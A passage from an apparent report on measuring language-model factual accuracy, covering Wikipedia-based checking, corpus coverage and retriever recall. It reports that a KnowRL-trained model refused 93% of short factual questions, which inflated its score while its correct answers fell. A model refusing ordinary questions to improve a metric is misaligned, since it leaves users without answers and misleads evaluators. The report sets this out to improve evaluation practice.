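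The three verdicts also give a range for accuracy. If Wikipedia and the judge made no mistakes, between 78.6% and 98.2% of GPT-5-mini's claims were true, counting only claims about those of its own subjects that had Wikipedia pages. The same range for Llama was 64.5% to 96.0%. Both ends of GPT-5-mini's range are higher, but the ranges overlap, so Wikipedia alone can't establish that GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

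Accuracy figures should be reported with the corpus's coverage and the retriever's recall, because changing the corpus can affect the score more than changing the model. When Amatya and colleagues switched from web results to Wikipedia pages, the untrained model's supported claims fell by more than half. The model trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward scored slightly below the untrained model against the web but significantly above it against Wikipedia. Reporting recall separately from coverage shows whether the retriever or the corpus needs fixing. Pavlíček and colleagues could tell gaps in the corpus from failed searches only because they had recorded both.

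Scores should also be reported with the number of claims and refusals. Amatya and colleagues found that training a model with another method, KnowRL, raised its score on short factual questions from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the score excluded refusals, which rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports that its model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, which rules out a similar effect.

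Finally, a checker should report undecided claims as undecided. For subjects without a Wikipedia page, the selected websites in *LLMPEDIA* supported more than half of the GPT-5-mini claims for which they had usable evidence. A checker limited to Wikipedia would have been wrong about most of those claims if it had reported them all as errors, and if it had accepted them all without comment, it would have marked the rest as correct without evidence.
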